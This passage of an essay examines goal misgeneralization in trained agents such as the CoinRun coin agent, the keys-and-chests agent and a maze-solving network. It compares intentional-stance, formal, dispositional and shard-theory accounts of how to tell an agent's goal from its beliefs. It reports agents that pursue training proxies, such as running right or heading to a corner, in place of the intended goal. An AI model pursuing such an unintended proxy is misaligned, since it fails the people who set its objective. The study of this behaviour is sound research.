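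If the goal itself is wrong, training has to favour a different one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the training objective from average reward to regret, the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score, so that training concentrates on levels where the agent falls far short. They also scored each agent on the proxy goal, without using that score in training, to make sure that low scores on the intended goal came from following the proxy and not from incompetence. In the keys game, they counted the keys the agent was carrying and treated having more keys than there were chests to open as a sign of too much interest in keys. This is a sensible check against incompetence, but it can't rule out a false belief about the chests.

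Fixing the stubborn forager would require changing how it learns from what it sees, because more information would not help it and there is nothing wrong with its goal.

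## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour: the intentional stance

So far we have asked which belief and which goal an agent really has. On one influential view, to have a goal is just to behave in a way that the goal helps us predict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this view, mainly for beliefs, in *True Believers* (1981).

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But to predict what the clock will do when full of liquid helium, we have to use the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict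 that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

### Assigning beliefs and desires

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit a system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. We credit people with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and with desires for whatever they believe is the best means to these ends. We assume perfect rationality at first and lower the standard as the behaviour requires. Attributing a false belief or a strange desire requires a special explanation.

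The rule for beliefs doesn't settle whether the coin agent has a wrong belief or a wrong goal. The coin is in plain view, so the agent ought to believe that it is there, but in training the agent only ever saw coins at the end of a level. A wrong belief and a wrong goal each need a special explanation, and the training levels provide one for both.

The rule for desires helps even less. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view for AI researchers, points out that we can't assume an AI system wants food or comfort. That makes it hard to know where to start, because the beliefs we attribute to the system depend on the desires we attribute to it, and vice versa. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can be fairly sure a dog wants food and can infer from its actions where it thinks the food is, but we are often unsure of both the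 goals and the beliefs of a language model.

A separate measure of beliefs would help. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities language models state are relatively good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. The CoinRun network can't state probabilities, so this method can't measure its beliefs.

### What this implies for a proxy

Dennett holds that a system believes something if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief. By the same standard, an agent pursues a proxy goal if its behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it pursues that goal.

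One objection is that this makes everything an agent. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was in the best possible place and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that the intentional stance gives us no new predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

The coin agent does better than the lectern on this test. "It wants to reach the end wall" and "it wants to get as far right as possible" both fit the original result, but they lead to different predictions about a wall that the agent can pass through, and the second prediction was correct. But a habit of moving right would lead to the same prediction, and Dennett's view doesn't clearly settle whether the agent then has a goal. He excludes the lectern because the intentional stance adds nothing, but he accepts the thermostat as a very simple case of a system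 with beliefs, although an engineer can predict it well without mentioning beliefs. He also holds that how well the stance works is an objective fact, even though nobody has to adopt it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by what it optimises. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, the device description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at the game of go", is very short. That network can play well without searching ahead, so a purely reactive network, such as the one in CoinRun, can still count as an agent on this approach.

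Let y be the system's actions and x its observations. The probability of the actions is

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x)

if the system is a device, and

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x)

if it is an agent. Here d is a possible device, u is a possible goal, and π_u is a policy that usually takes one of the best actions for u. The weights w express how plausible the observer finds each possibility in advance. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_d + M_g).

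Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the cell in front of it, while an agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. The calculation classed the triangle as an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classed the triangle as a device when it ran in circles, and also when it turned at each wall it met.

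These verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might say the second of those triangles wanted to avoid walls, but this was not among their four candidate goals. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The researchers scored each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower is better. The device explanation scored 64.5. The agent explanation scored 30.3 if the agent could switch goals and 92.1 if it could not, so the observer would attribute this path to an agent only after considering agents that can switch goals.

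The weights given to the descriptions also matter. In theory, one could give each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. But one can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a planning program, so the device description is longer by at most that program's length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising devices for long computations. They note that everything may then look like an agent, and propose lowering the weights of agents to compensate, for example to 2^−2ℓ. This is a reasonable fix, but it lets the observer partly decide where the boundary between agents and devices lies.

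### The formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition, Definition 2.1, on the same two mixtures. For a path τ through an environment, they are

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

where R is a possible reward function and η is the observer's prior, the probability given to each reward function or device in advance. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes there. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to work out which goals are likely:

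η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

To check the definition, the researchers generated four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid, using fixed rules instead of training a network. The misgeneralizing policy took the shortest path to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. The policy with a capability failure started in an unfamiliar place and moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed its route from training.

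| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes competent from incompetent behaviour, as the researchers wanted, but not an agent that uses the old position as a cue from one that has it as a goal. An agent that used the old position as a cue to the real goal and, like the stubborn forager, never updated its belief would take the same path as an agent that wanted the old square for its own sake. The calculation leaves out the first agent because it assumes that any agent seeking the real goal knows where that goal is. If an observer included the first agent and initially thought it a quarter as likely as the second, seeing any number of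 these paths would not change that ratio.

Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows for agents with imperfect models of their surroundings, but their experiments also assume that agents know where everything is. Arghal and colleagues list the conditions under which behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The agent must observe everything, act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. An agent that fails to notice that the goal has moved does not meet these conditions.

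The prior over goals can also change the verdict. Langosco and colleagues gave equal prior probability to every accessible square and to the real goal, wherever it was. Under such a prior, each goal gets less probability as the observer considers more of them. In the misgeneralization case, the agent mixture leads by 15.9, a factor of about 8 million if these are natural logarithms. Considering 8 million times as many goals would cancel that lead if none of the extra goals fitted the path. The increase could be that large in a game played from pixels, which has far more possible goals than a small grid. The observer could score many paths together to outweigh the prior, but Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

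They calculated the mixtures only for the grid. The same calculation for CoinRun might show that a device that moves right and jumps at obstacles predicts the coin agent's route about as well as any goal does, much as a simple rule predicted the triangle that turned at walls. CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, might then fail to meet the formal definition.

### Scoring a single goal

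MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a given goal predicts an agent's decisions than random guessing does. An agent can pursue a goal badly, so they consider every level of success that is possible and, for each level, take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision d in a situation s, this policy is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

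where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the decision and β measures how strongly the agent favours better options. With n options, the agent's maximum-entropy goal-directedness towards U is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting value of β is ln 2, which gives a predicted probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 for going towards the cheese. The score is then

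0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such avoidance a negative score instead.

We can extend the example to test whether the measure distinguishes a cue from a goal. Suppose a light comes on at one side, the cheese is on that side 90% of the time, and the mouse always goes to the light. The goal of being at the light predicts every choice and scores 0.69. If the mouse can't see the cheese, the goal of getting cheese also predicts every choice and gets the same score. If the mouse can see the cheese, that goal predicts only 90% of its choices. The score for cheese then falls to 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2, or about 0.37, which is lower than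 the score for the light.

The result therefore depends on what we think the mouse can see. In CoinRun, the network's input includes the pixels of a displaced coin. An observer who assumes the network knows everything in its input will give the coin a low score, even if the network can't recognise a coin in that position.

In CoinRun's training levels, the measure can't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, because the two are the same event there and must score the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations where that behaviour has been measured. They suggest that testing a system under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that correlate with them, but leave this to future work.

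The measure also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are connected to a final outcome only through an intermediate outcome, the intermediate outcome scores at least as high as the final one. They call such intermediate outcomes pseudo-terminal goals. For example, if a mouse opens a door only because there is always cheese behind it, opening the door will score at least as high as getting the cheese.

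In one of their experiments, the goal that best predicted a policy's behaviour was not the goal the policy was meant to achieve. The researchers computed the best policy for reaching any square in a goal region and enlarged the region in steps. With the largest region, the reward they had used scored 18.9, while a utility function fitted to the policy's behaviour scored about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better. If an agent's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour, then this agent's goal was to reach only the nearest squares, at least until something blocked the way to them.

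### Attributing a belief and a goal together

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat an agent's beliefs as unknown from the start. They introduce the teleo-environment, an imagined world that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a success signal the agent doesn't see. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to an agent if the agent's policy is optimal for achieving at least one success in it. The teleo-environment need not resemble the real world, so it represents what the agent believes as well as what it wants.

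This allows the cue reading of the coin agent. We can imagine one world where the coin is always at the right-hand end and touching it counts as success, and another where reaching the end counts as success. If running right is the best policy in both, an observer may attribute either world to the agent.

McGregor and colleagues also show that goals can affect which beliefs an agent seems to have. Suppose an agent's first move has a 0.9 chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the agent ends up in room X, and if it fails, in room Y. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. An agent that needs only one success should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and its choice makes no difference. Someone watching might instead conclude that it wrongly believed it was in Y.

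However, the framework is very permissive. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, and that for any deterministic policy there is an imagined world in which it is the only optimal policy. They construct this world by supposing that any departure from what the system actually does would permanently destroy its chance of success. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that wants to make exactly the moves it makes. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

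I think Orseau and colleagues have a partial answer.

Describing a world that punishes every departure from a policy takes about as many bits as describing the policy itself, so a prior that favours short descriptions would give that world little weight. But then the choice between attributions again depends mostly on the prior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to say which attributions are better, and suspect that the answer may lie in the limits on an agent's memory and reasoning. As it stands, the framework allows both the cue reading and the goal reading.

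### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or a network's internal states. Three of its examples are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In the first, there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. In the second, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

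MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system has zero goal-directedness towards a utility that its decisions cannot influence. This result applies to the mouse without cheese, because nothing it does can get it any. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. That is true, but the measure is meant to quantify the evidence for a goal, and in this case there is none.

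Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same result may rule out the stone having a goal. It does so if we model the stone as choosing between moves that have no effect. But if we model it as having a real choice between left, right and staying put, and as always staying, it gets the highest possible score for wanting to stay where it is. As with Dennett's lectern, the mistake is to count moves that the stone cannot make among its options.

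They are less sure about the black hole. The mouse's decision does affect its route, so the result may not strictly apply, depending on what "influence" means. But the formula still gives zero, because if both directions have the same expected utility, π_β gives each a probability of ½ for every value of β, which is no better than guessing. The score can rise above zero only if the observer assumes that the mouse prefers one route into the black hole to another.

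The first example is harder to deal with if the mouse runs straight to the corner where there used to be cheese and searches it. No decision can get it any cheese, so its score for cheese is zero, while its score for being in that corner is high. Yet most people would say that it is looking for cheese. To get that answer, we would have to score the mouse's decisions in the world it believes it is in, and we would need some other way of finding out what it believes.

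## Goals as dispositions: what the agent would do

On the dispositional account of desire, wanting something is a disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise, as a fragile vase tends to shatter if someone drops it. In a 1984 definition that Stanley examines in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that to want P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P if one's beliefs were true. For example, a mouse may search an empty corner because it believes there is cheese there. If that belief were true, going to the corner would get it the cheese, so the mouse counts as wanting cheese even though the corner is empty.

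One trip to the corner doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be in the corner. Stalnaker's definition applies whatever the agent's beliefs are, so we have to ask what the mouse would do if it believed the cheese was somewhere else. If it would go there instead, it is disposed to get cheese rather than to be in the corner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains why a dispositional theory of desire needs to include beliefs. If wanting something were just being disposed to act so as to bring it about, a woman who tends to stutter would want to stutter. Many philosophers prefer a version associated with Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, on which to want P is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about P. Someone who wants a mango will try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks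 there are mangoes. The woman's stutter does not depend on what she thinks would make her stutter.

Even this version may count too many dispositions as goals. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and who serves that way because the thought makes him nervous, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce an outcome, and that the player's belief doesn't have the function of producing double faults. But training strengthened the coin agent's tendency to run right because doing so led to the coin, so one could argue that the function of its running is to get coins, even when it runs past them. That may fairly describe how the tendency arose, but it doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

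### Persistence and plasticity

An older approach tries to define goals without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two criteria, plasticity and persistence. A system's behaviour is plastic if the system can reach an end state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the concentration. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) still uses both criteria, and holds that a system can be directed at a goal without having intentions.

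The coin agent does well on persistence, since it got past obstacles to the right-hand end in many different levels. The evidence for plasticity is weaker, because the agent always started on the left. One could test plasticity with a level whose only route to the right begins with a detour to the left. An agent directed at the right-hand end should take the detour, but one with only a habit of moving right and jumping at obstacles would get stuck.

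Dennett's lectern fails these criteria because it stays wherever someone pushes it. A marble in a bowl meets them, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, yet nobody thinks that being at the bottom is its goal.

Bedau examines several attempts to exclude such cases. Requiring at least two independent influences excludes the marble, but not a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes that pendulum, but not one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the blood. Nagel finally proposed that the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbance and correction. But the bowl's structure does this too, since the marble would no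 longer return if someone smashed the bowl. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

Smith's version suggests another way to exclude the marble. An animal looking for food goes left if it comes to believe that the food is on the left, but the marble's path doesn't depend on any belief about how to reach the bottom. On this view, persistence and plasticity are evidence of a goal, but to have one, an agent also needs beliefs that guide its behaviour.

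### Dispositions and predictions

On the dispositional account, a goal is a property like fragility. A vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, fragility seems to be a perfectly real property, and the vase apparently has it because of its irregular atomic structure. An agent likewise has its goal whether or not anyone uses that goal to make predictions. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, an observer who considers millions of extra goals may stop classing a system as an agent, but the system's dispositions don't change.

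The two views are closer than this suggests, because Dennett also thinks that how well the intentional stance works is an objective fact. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in a comment under *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), calls views like Dennett's a close cousin of dispositionalism. But the two can differ on whether a simple agent has a goal. If "move right and jump" predicts everything the coin agent has done as well as any goal does, there is little predictive reason to credit it with a goal, but a dispositionalist would still want to know whether it would take the detour.

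### Right or wall

Because the agent can pass through the end wall, its behavior there distinguishes a disposition to reach the wall from a disposition to go as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent trying to reach the wall should stay there, or return after passing through. Their agent kept going every time, so it had no persistent disposition to be at the wall.

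The critic's estimate of future reward, by contrast, was highest just before the end wall. When the researchers mapped which parts of the image most affected this estimate, the wall showed up at least as strongly as the coin. They conclude that the policy and the critic learned different proxies, and call the policy's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

On the dispositional account, the network has at most one goal while it is playing, not two, because a goal is a disposition to act and the critic's estimate does not affect any action.

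During training, the critic does affect what the agent learns to do. In the simplest methods of this type, training makes an action more frequent if the quantity

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

is positive, and less frequent if it is negative. Here r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and γ is the discount for delay. Suppose training continued with the permeable wall, and the critic's estimate was 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. If γ is 0.999, stepping through the wall gives δ = 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9 ≈ −3, so the agent would start to do it less. The critic would meanwhile learn that there was no reward at the wall and lower its estimate, so the effect would probably not last. But for a while, the network and its training process together would have a disposition towards the wall that the network alone does not have.

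The network may also have no goal at all. It is clearly disposed to move right, but Smith's version requires it to do whatever it believes will get it farther right. A network that only maps images to moves may not have such beliefs. The detour would test this better than the permeable wall, although a network without memory might fail it through lack of ability.

### Hidden dispositions

Philosophers used to think that something has a disposition if it would give a certain response to a certain stimulus. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis reports that C. B. Martin had decisively refuted this analysis. One problem is that something else can prevent the response. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, although it would not break if dropped. Philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility.

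The coin agent might likewise have a masked disposition to get coins. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Portia, who wants a Porsche but doesn't buy one because she also wants to avoid financial ruin. She is disposed to buy the car, but her other desire masks this disposition. They also describe Millie, who wants to drink milk but leaves the only milk in her refrigerator because it is spoiled. They argue that she need not have a masked disposition to drink spoiled milk. Her disposition may instead be selective, covering only some kinds of milk.

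If the coin agent is like Portia, it is disposed to get coins anywhere but more strongly disposed to run right. If it is like Millie, it is disposed to get coins only at the end of a level. An experimenter could offer it two equally fast and safe routes to the right, with a coin on one of them. Getting the coin wouldn't slow the agent down, so an agent like Portia should usually choose that route. An agent like Millie should have no preference, and neither should one that has no disposition to get coins.

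Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing that has the disposition. If it can't, an agent whose own tendency to run right always prevails has no disposition to get coins elsewhere. Ashwell (2010) argues that masks can be internal in this way. *Desires and Dispositions* (Ashwell 2009) gives the example of wanting coffee for the taste while also wanting to avoid it in order to sleep, and argues that such conflicting desires involve conflicting dispositions to act. This is plausible for people, who often feel torn. But if we allow internal masks without restriction, we could credit the coin agent with any number of desires that never affect what it does. It seems reasonable to require that the masked disposition would show in some situation, such as the one with two routes.

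Incapacity can also hide a disposition. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) treats physical incapacity as a clear excuse for not behaving as expected, but ignorance of related facts as only a partial one. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. It is hard to say whether he believes there is beer in the fridge. A coin agent that sees a displaced coin but doesn't recognise it as a coin is in a similar position, so its failure to pick up the coin is some evidence, though not conclusive, that it doesn't want coins.

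### Defining desires by beliefs

Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other. On his account, someone who believes P tends to act in ways that would help to fulfil their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. This circularity brings back the difficulty of telling a wrong belief from a wrong goal.

Stalnaker avoids this problem by adding a condition on belief that does not mention desires. A belief that P must also be a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if P is true, and because P is true. The state indicates P much as a tree's rings indicate its age. In principle, researchers could look for internal quantities in the CoinRun network that track the coin's position, and use them to infer the network's goal. But it is hard to decide which conditions are optimal. If they are those of the training levels, a feature that responds to the coin may indicate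 the end of the level just as well.

Schwitzgebel instead replies that the circle is a problem only for someone who wants to replace all talk of beliefs with talk of something else. If we only want to know whether a person has one particular belief, we can take their other beliefs and desires for granted. This works well for people, because we usually know a good deal about what they want, but we can take much less for granted with a trained network.

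### Which situations count

We must also decide which hypothetical situations count. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns that if we draw the conditions too broadly, every desire trivially comes with a disposition, since people would bring about whatever they want if they could. If we draw them too narrowly, we can't tell goals apart. If we count only CoinRun's training levels, for example, the agent is equally disposed to reach the coin, the wall and the right-hand side, because it reliably reaches all three. Tests that move the coin rule out the coin, at least as its main goal, and tests with a permeable wall rule out the wall.

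One way to identify an agent's goal is to consider every situation in which it is still competent and see which outcome it continues to reach. Situations in which its view of the game is corrupted would not count, because it would no longer get past obstacles. This rule is somewhat vague, since we have to judge competence without already assuming a goal. But the agent's dispositions, such as whether it would stop at a wall it could pass through, don't depend on which situations we consider relevant to its goal.

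What a network with fixed weights would do after further training should not count toward its goals. Further training produces a different agent, just as training with 2% of coins placed at random does. If we included what a network would do after any possible training, almost every network would have almost every goal.

Some learning should count as part of what an agent is disposed to do. An animal that finds food by trial and error is using an ability it already has, and so is a network with memory that adjusts to a new level as it plays. A reasonable rule is to include changes the agent makes through its own normal operation and exclude changes someone else makes to it. Systems whose weights keep changing during use are borderline cases.

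### Partial fit

Schwitzgebel's theory leaves room for agents that only partly have a belief or a goal. Each belief has a profile of typical dispositions to act, feel and think, and a person has the belief if they match the profile closely enough. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine but correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a man. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes the rule or that she doesn't. Once we know everything she is disposed to do, feel and think, there is no further fact about what she really believes. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* extends the theory to desires, so a dieter torn over a chocolate cake may be in between wanting it and not wanting it.

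The agent in Keys and Chests is a good candidate for such a description. It goes out of its way to collect surplus keys, but it also uses up keys to open chests, and it occasionally abandons the remaining chests to chase the keys displayed in the corner. There may be no answer to whether it really wants keys. The same question arises for a maze network that goes to the cheese in some layouts and to a corner in others.

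Schwitzgebel also denies that people have a definite number of desires, so we may not need to decide whether the coin agent has one goal, two or none. The agent matches the profile for getting farther right fairly well, at least in its behaviour. It matches the profile for getting coins weakly if at all, and the profile for staying at the wall hardly at all.

Such a description is useful to the extent that the dispositions in a profile tend to occur together. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that the profiles would be of little use if most people were like Ellen. People who match part of a profile usually match the rest, but we can't assume this for trained networks. Throughout training, the coin agent behaved just as an agent that wanted coins would, but most of the resemblance disappeared when the coin moved.

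Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, discusses Schwitzgebel's distinction between superficial and deep accounts of belief. Superficial accounts identify a belief with a pattern in surface phenomena such as behaviour, while deep accounts identify it with whatever causes that pattern. For Schwitzgebel, an agent's internal structure matters only because it produces the agent's dispositions. But that structure also determines which dispositions occur together, so anyone trying to predict how a network will behave in a new situation has good reason to look for the cause.

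## Goals as internal circuits: shard theory and the maze network

Shard theory is an attempt to describe that cause. It holds that an agent's goals are computations that past reinforcement built into it, each of which steers its behaviour in certain contexts. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022 to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward centre responds, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke.

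If the theory is right, "the coin agent pursues the right-hand end" is partly a claim about the network's internals, and it could be false even if it predicts every move anyone has seen. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* similarly defines an agent as mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. A program that solves mazes might search them systematically or just use good rules of thumb. A commenter objected that two such programs would behave alike only in the mazes someone had tested. That seems right, and it is a good reason to look at the mechanism, which may show what the programs will do in other mazes.

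### How reinforcement builds a shard

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), applies the account to artificial networks as well as brains. It starts with a baby who moves mostly at random and eventually gets a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar triggers the brain's reward circuitry, which can't isolate the computation responsible and so strengthens whatever was running shortly before. One of those computations might be "if there is a bright red disc in the middle of the view, reach for it", which gets stronger each time reaching leads to sugar. Random twitches also gain a little strength at first, but they mostly fail to take hold because they don't reliably lead to sugar.

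Shards can also combine. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to reach, the sugar strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Small shards grow into larger ones that respond to more situations and draw on a richer model of the world. Udell thinks of the large ones as negotiating with each other. For example, someone might turn down a prestigious law school because it could make them more egotistical, which would work against most of what they value.

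A simple shard, on the other hand, is only a fixed sequence of behaviour that a certain observation triggers. "Move right, and jump when there is an obstacle" would be a shard, and so would a computation that finds a way to the right-hand end by any available route. Shard theory is therefore compatible with both the habit and goal readings of the coin agent. To decide between them, we would have to know what kind of shard the agent has.

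Udell describes in words how shards combine. One simple way to write it down is to let each shard i add a bid bᵢ(a, s) to the score of action a in situation s:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ bᵢ(a, s))

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork where one path leads to a corner and the other to cheese. One shard always bids 1 for the corner path. Another bids 3 for the cheese path when the cheese is near and 0 when it is far. The mouse then goes for nearby cheese with probability 0.88 and for distant cheese with probability 0.27.

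### Why a proxy can take hold beside the rewarded thing

Udell predicts that relatively unintelligent agents will acquire many proxies. Any feature that the network can represent and that brings some additional reinforcement during training should gain some lasting influence. Udell also mentions two rival views, that training instils a single proxy at random or that the agent always comes to seek reinforcement itself.

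A learning rule from animal psychology, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, shows how two features can share the credit. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of two features that always appear together, and r the reward that follows. After each trial,

V₁ ← V₁ + α₁(r − V₁ − V₂)

V₂ ← V₂ + α₂(r − V₁ − V₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the speeds at which the animal learns about each feature. If r is 1, both values start at zero and the speeds are equal, each value rises to 0.5, and the animal values both features. If it learns about one feature nine times as fast, the values end at 0.9 and 0.1. An agent like this would mostly follow one feature and respond only weakly to the other, which is roughly how the coin agent treats coins. But if V₁ has already reached 1 before the other feature appears, there is no reward left to explain, and V₂ stays at zero.

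Brown and Young drew on models of this kind and found something similar in their maze agents. They trained many of the agents to reach one coloured shape and then another. The agents stayed somewhat attracted to features of the first object even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, but they valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the training order could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

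These results support the idea that several proxies can persist in one agent. They also suggest that an established proxy can prevent a useful new one from taking hold. Udell's prediction arguably allows for this, since a feature that only duplicates an established one adds little reinforcement.

### The detour test

Team Shard, the research group behind Udell's overview, proposed a test of which proxies an agent has come to value. The experimenter takes the agent off-distribution, offers it several proxies placed so that moving toward one takes it away from another, and then varies the distances. The agent should never go out of its way for a proxy it does not value at all.

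The test rules out things that the agent merely picks up in passing, such as coins that lie on the coin agent's route.

But an agent that uses the proxy as a cue would pass too. The forager and the lamp seeker will both accept a detour to the lamp with a penalty of up to 9, and an agent that wants keys only to open chests will also go out of its way for a key. Even a learned reaction can make an animal lose food, as when Williams and Williams's pigeons pecked at a lit disc. Accepting a detour therefore does not show that an agent wants the proxy for its own sake, although refusing a very small one is good evidence that it doesn't value the proxy.

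The experimenter can rule out agents that rely on a cue by showing the agent where the target is before offering the detour. This works only if the agent recognises the target in its new place, which was the difficulty with the coin agent. The test has a better chance of working with another network.

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

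Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks closely. In its training, the cheese lay somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares, so running to the corner was not enough to earn the reward, whereas running to the right-hand end was enough in CoinRun. If training simply selected whichever goal earned the most reward, this network should seek the cheese and not the corner.

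Mini and colleagues ran the network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and looked at the decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. They excluded mazes without such a square and mazes with cheese in the training region, leaving 5,239 runs. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In the rest, it went to the corner or to neither.

The choice was fairly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to three distances:

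- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The network was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. In mazes held back for checking, the regression predicted correctly 82.4% of the time, while always predicting "reaches the cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. (With two options, the bidding formula is itself a logistic regression, so this is close to measuring the bids.)

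Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. But an agent with one fixed set of preferences could behave much like this if it liked both the cheese and the corner and cared less about things farther away. Sensitivity to straight-line distance would be evidence against this explanation, because walls make that distance irrelevant to planning a route. The evidence for this sensitivity is fairly weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the number of steps because the two have a correlation of 0.886. Mini and colleagues suspect that both matter, but are more confident about the steps.

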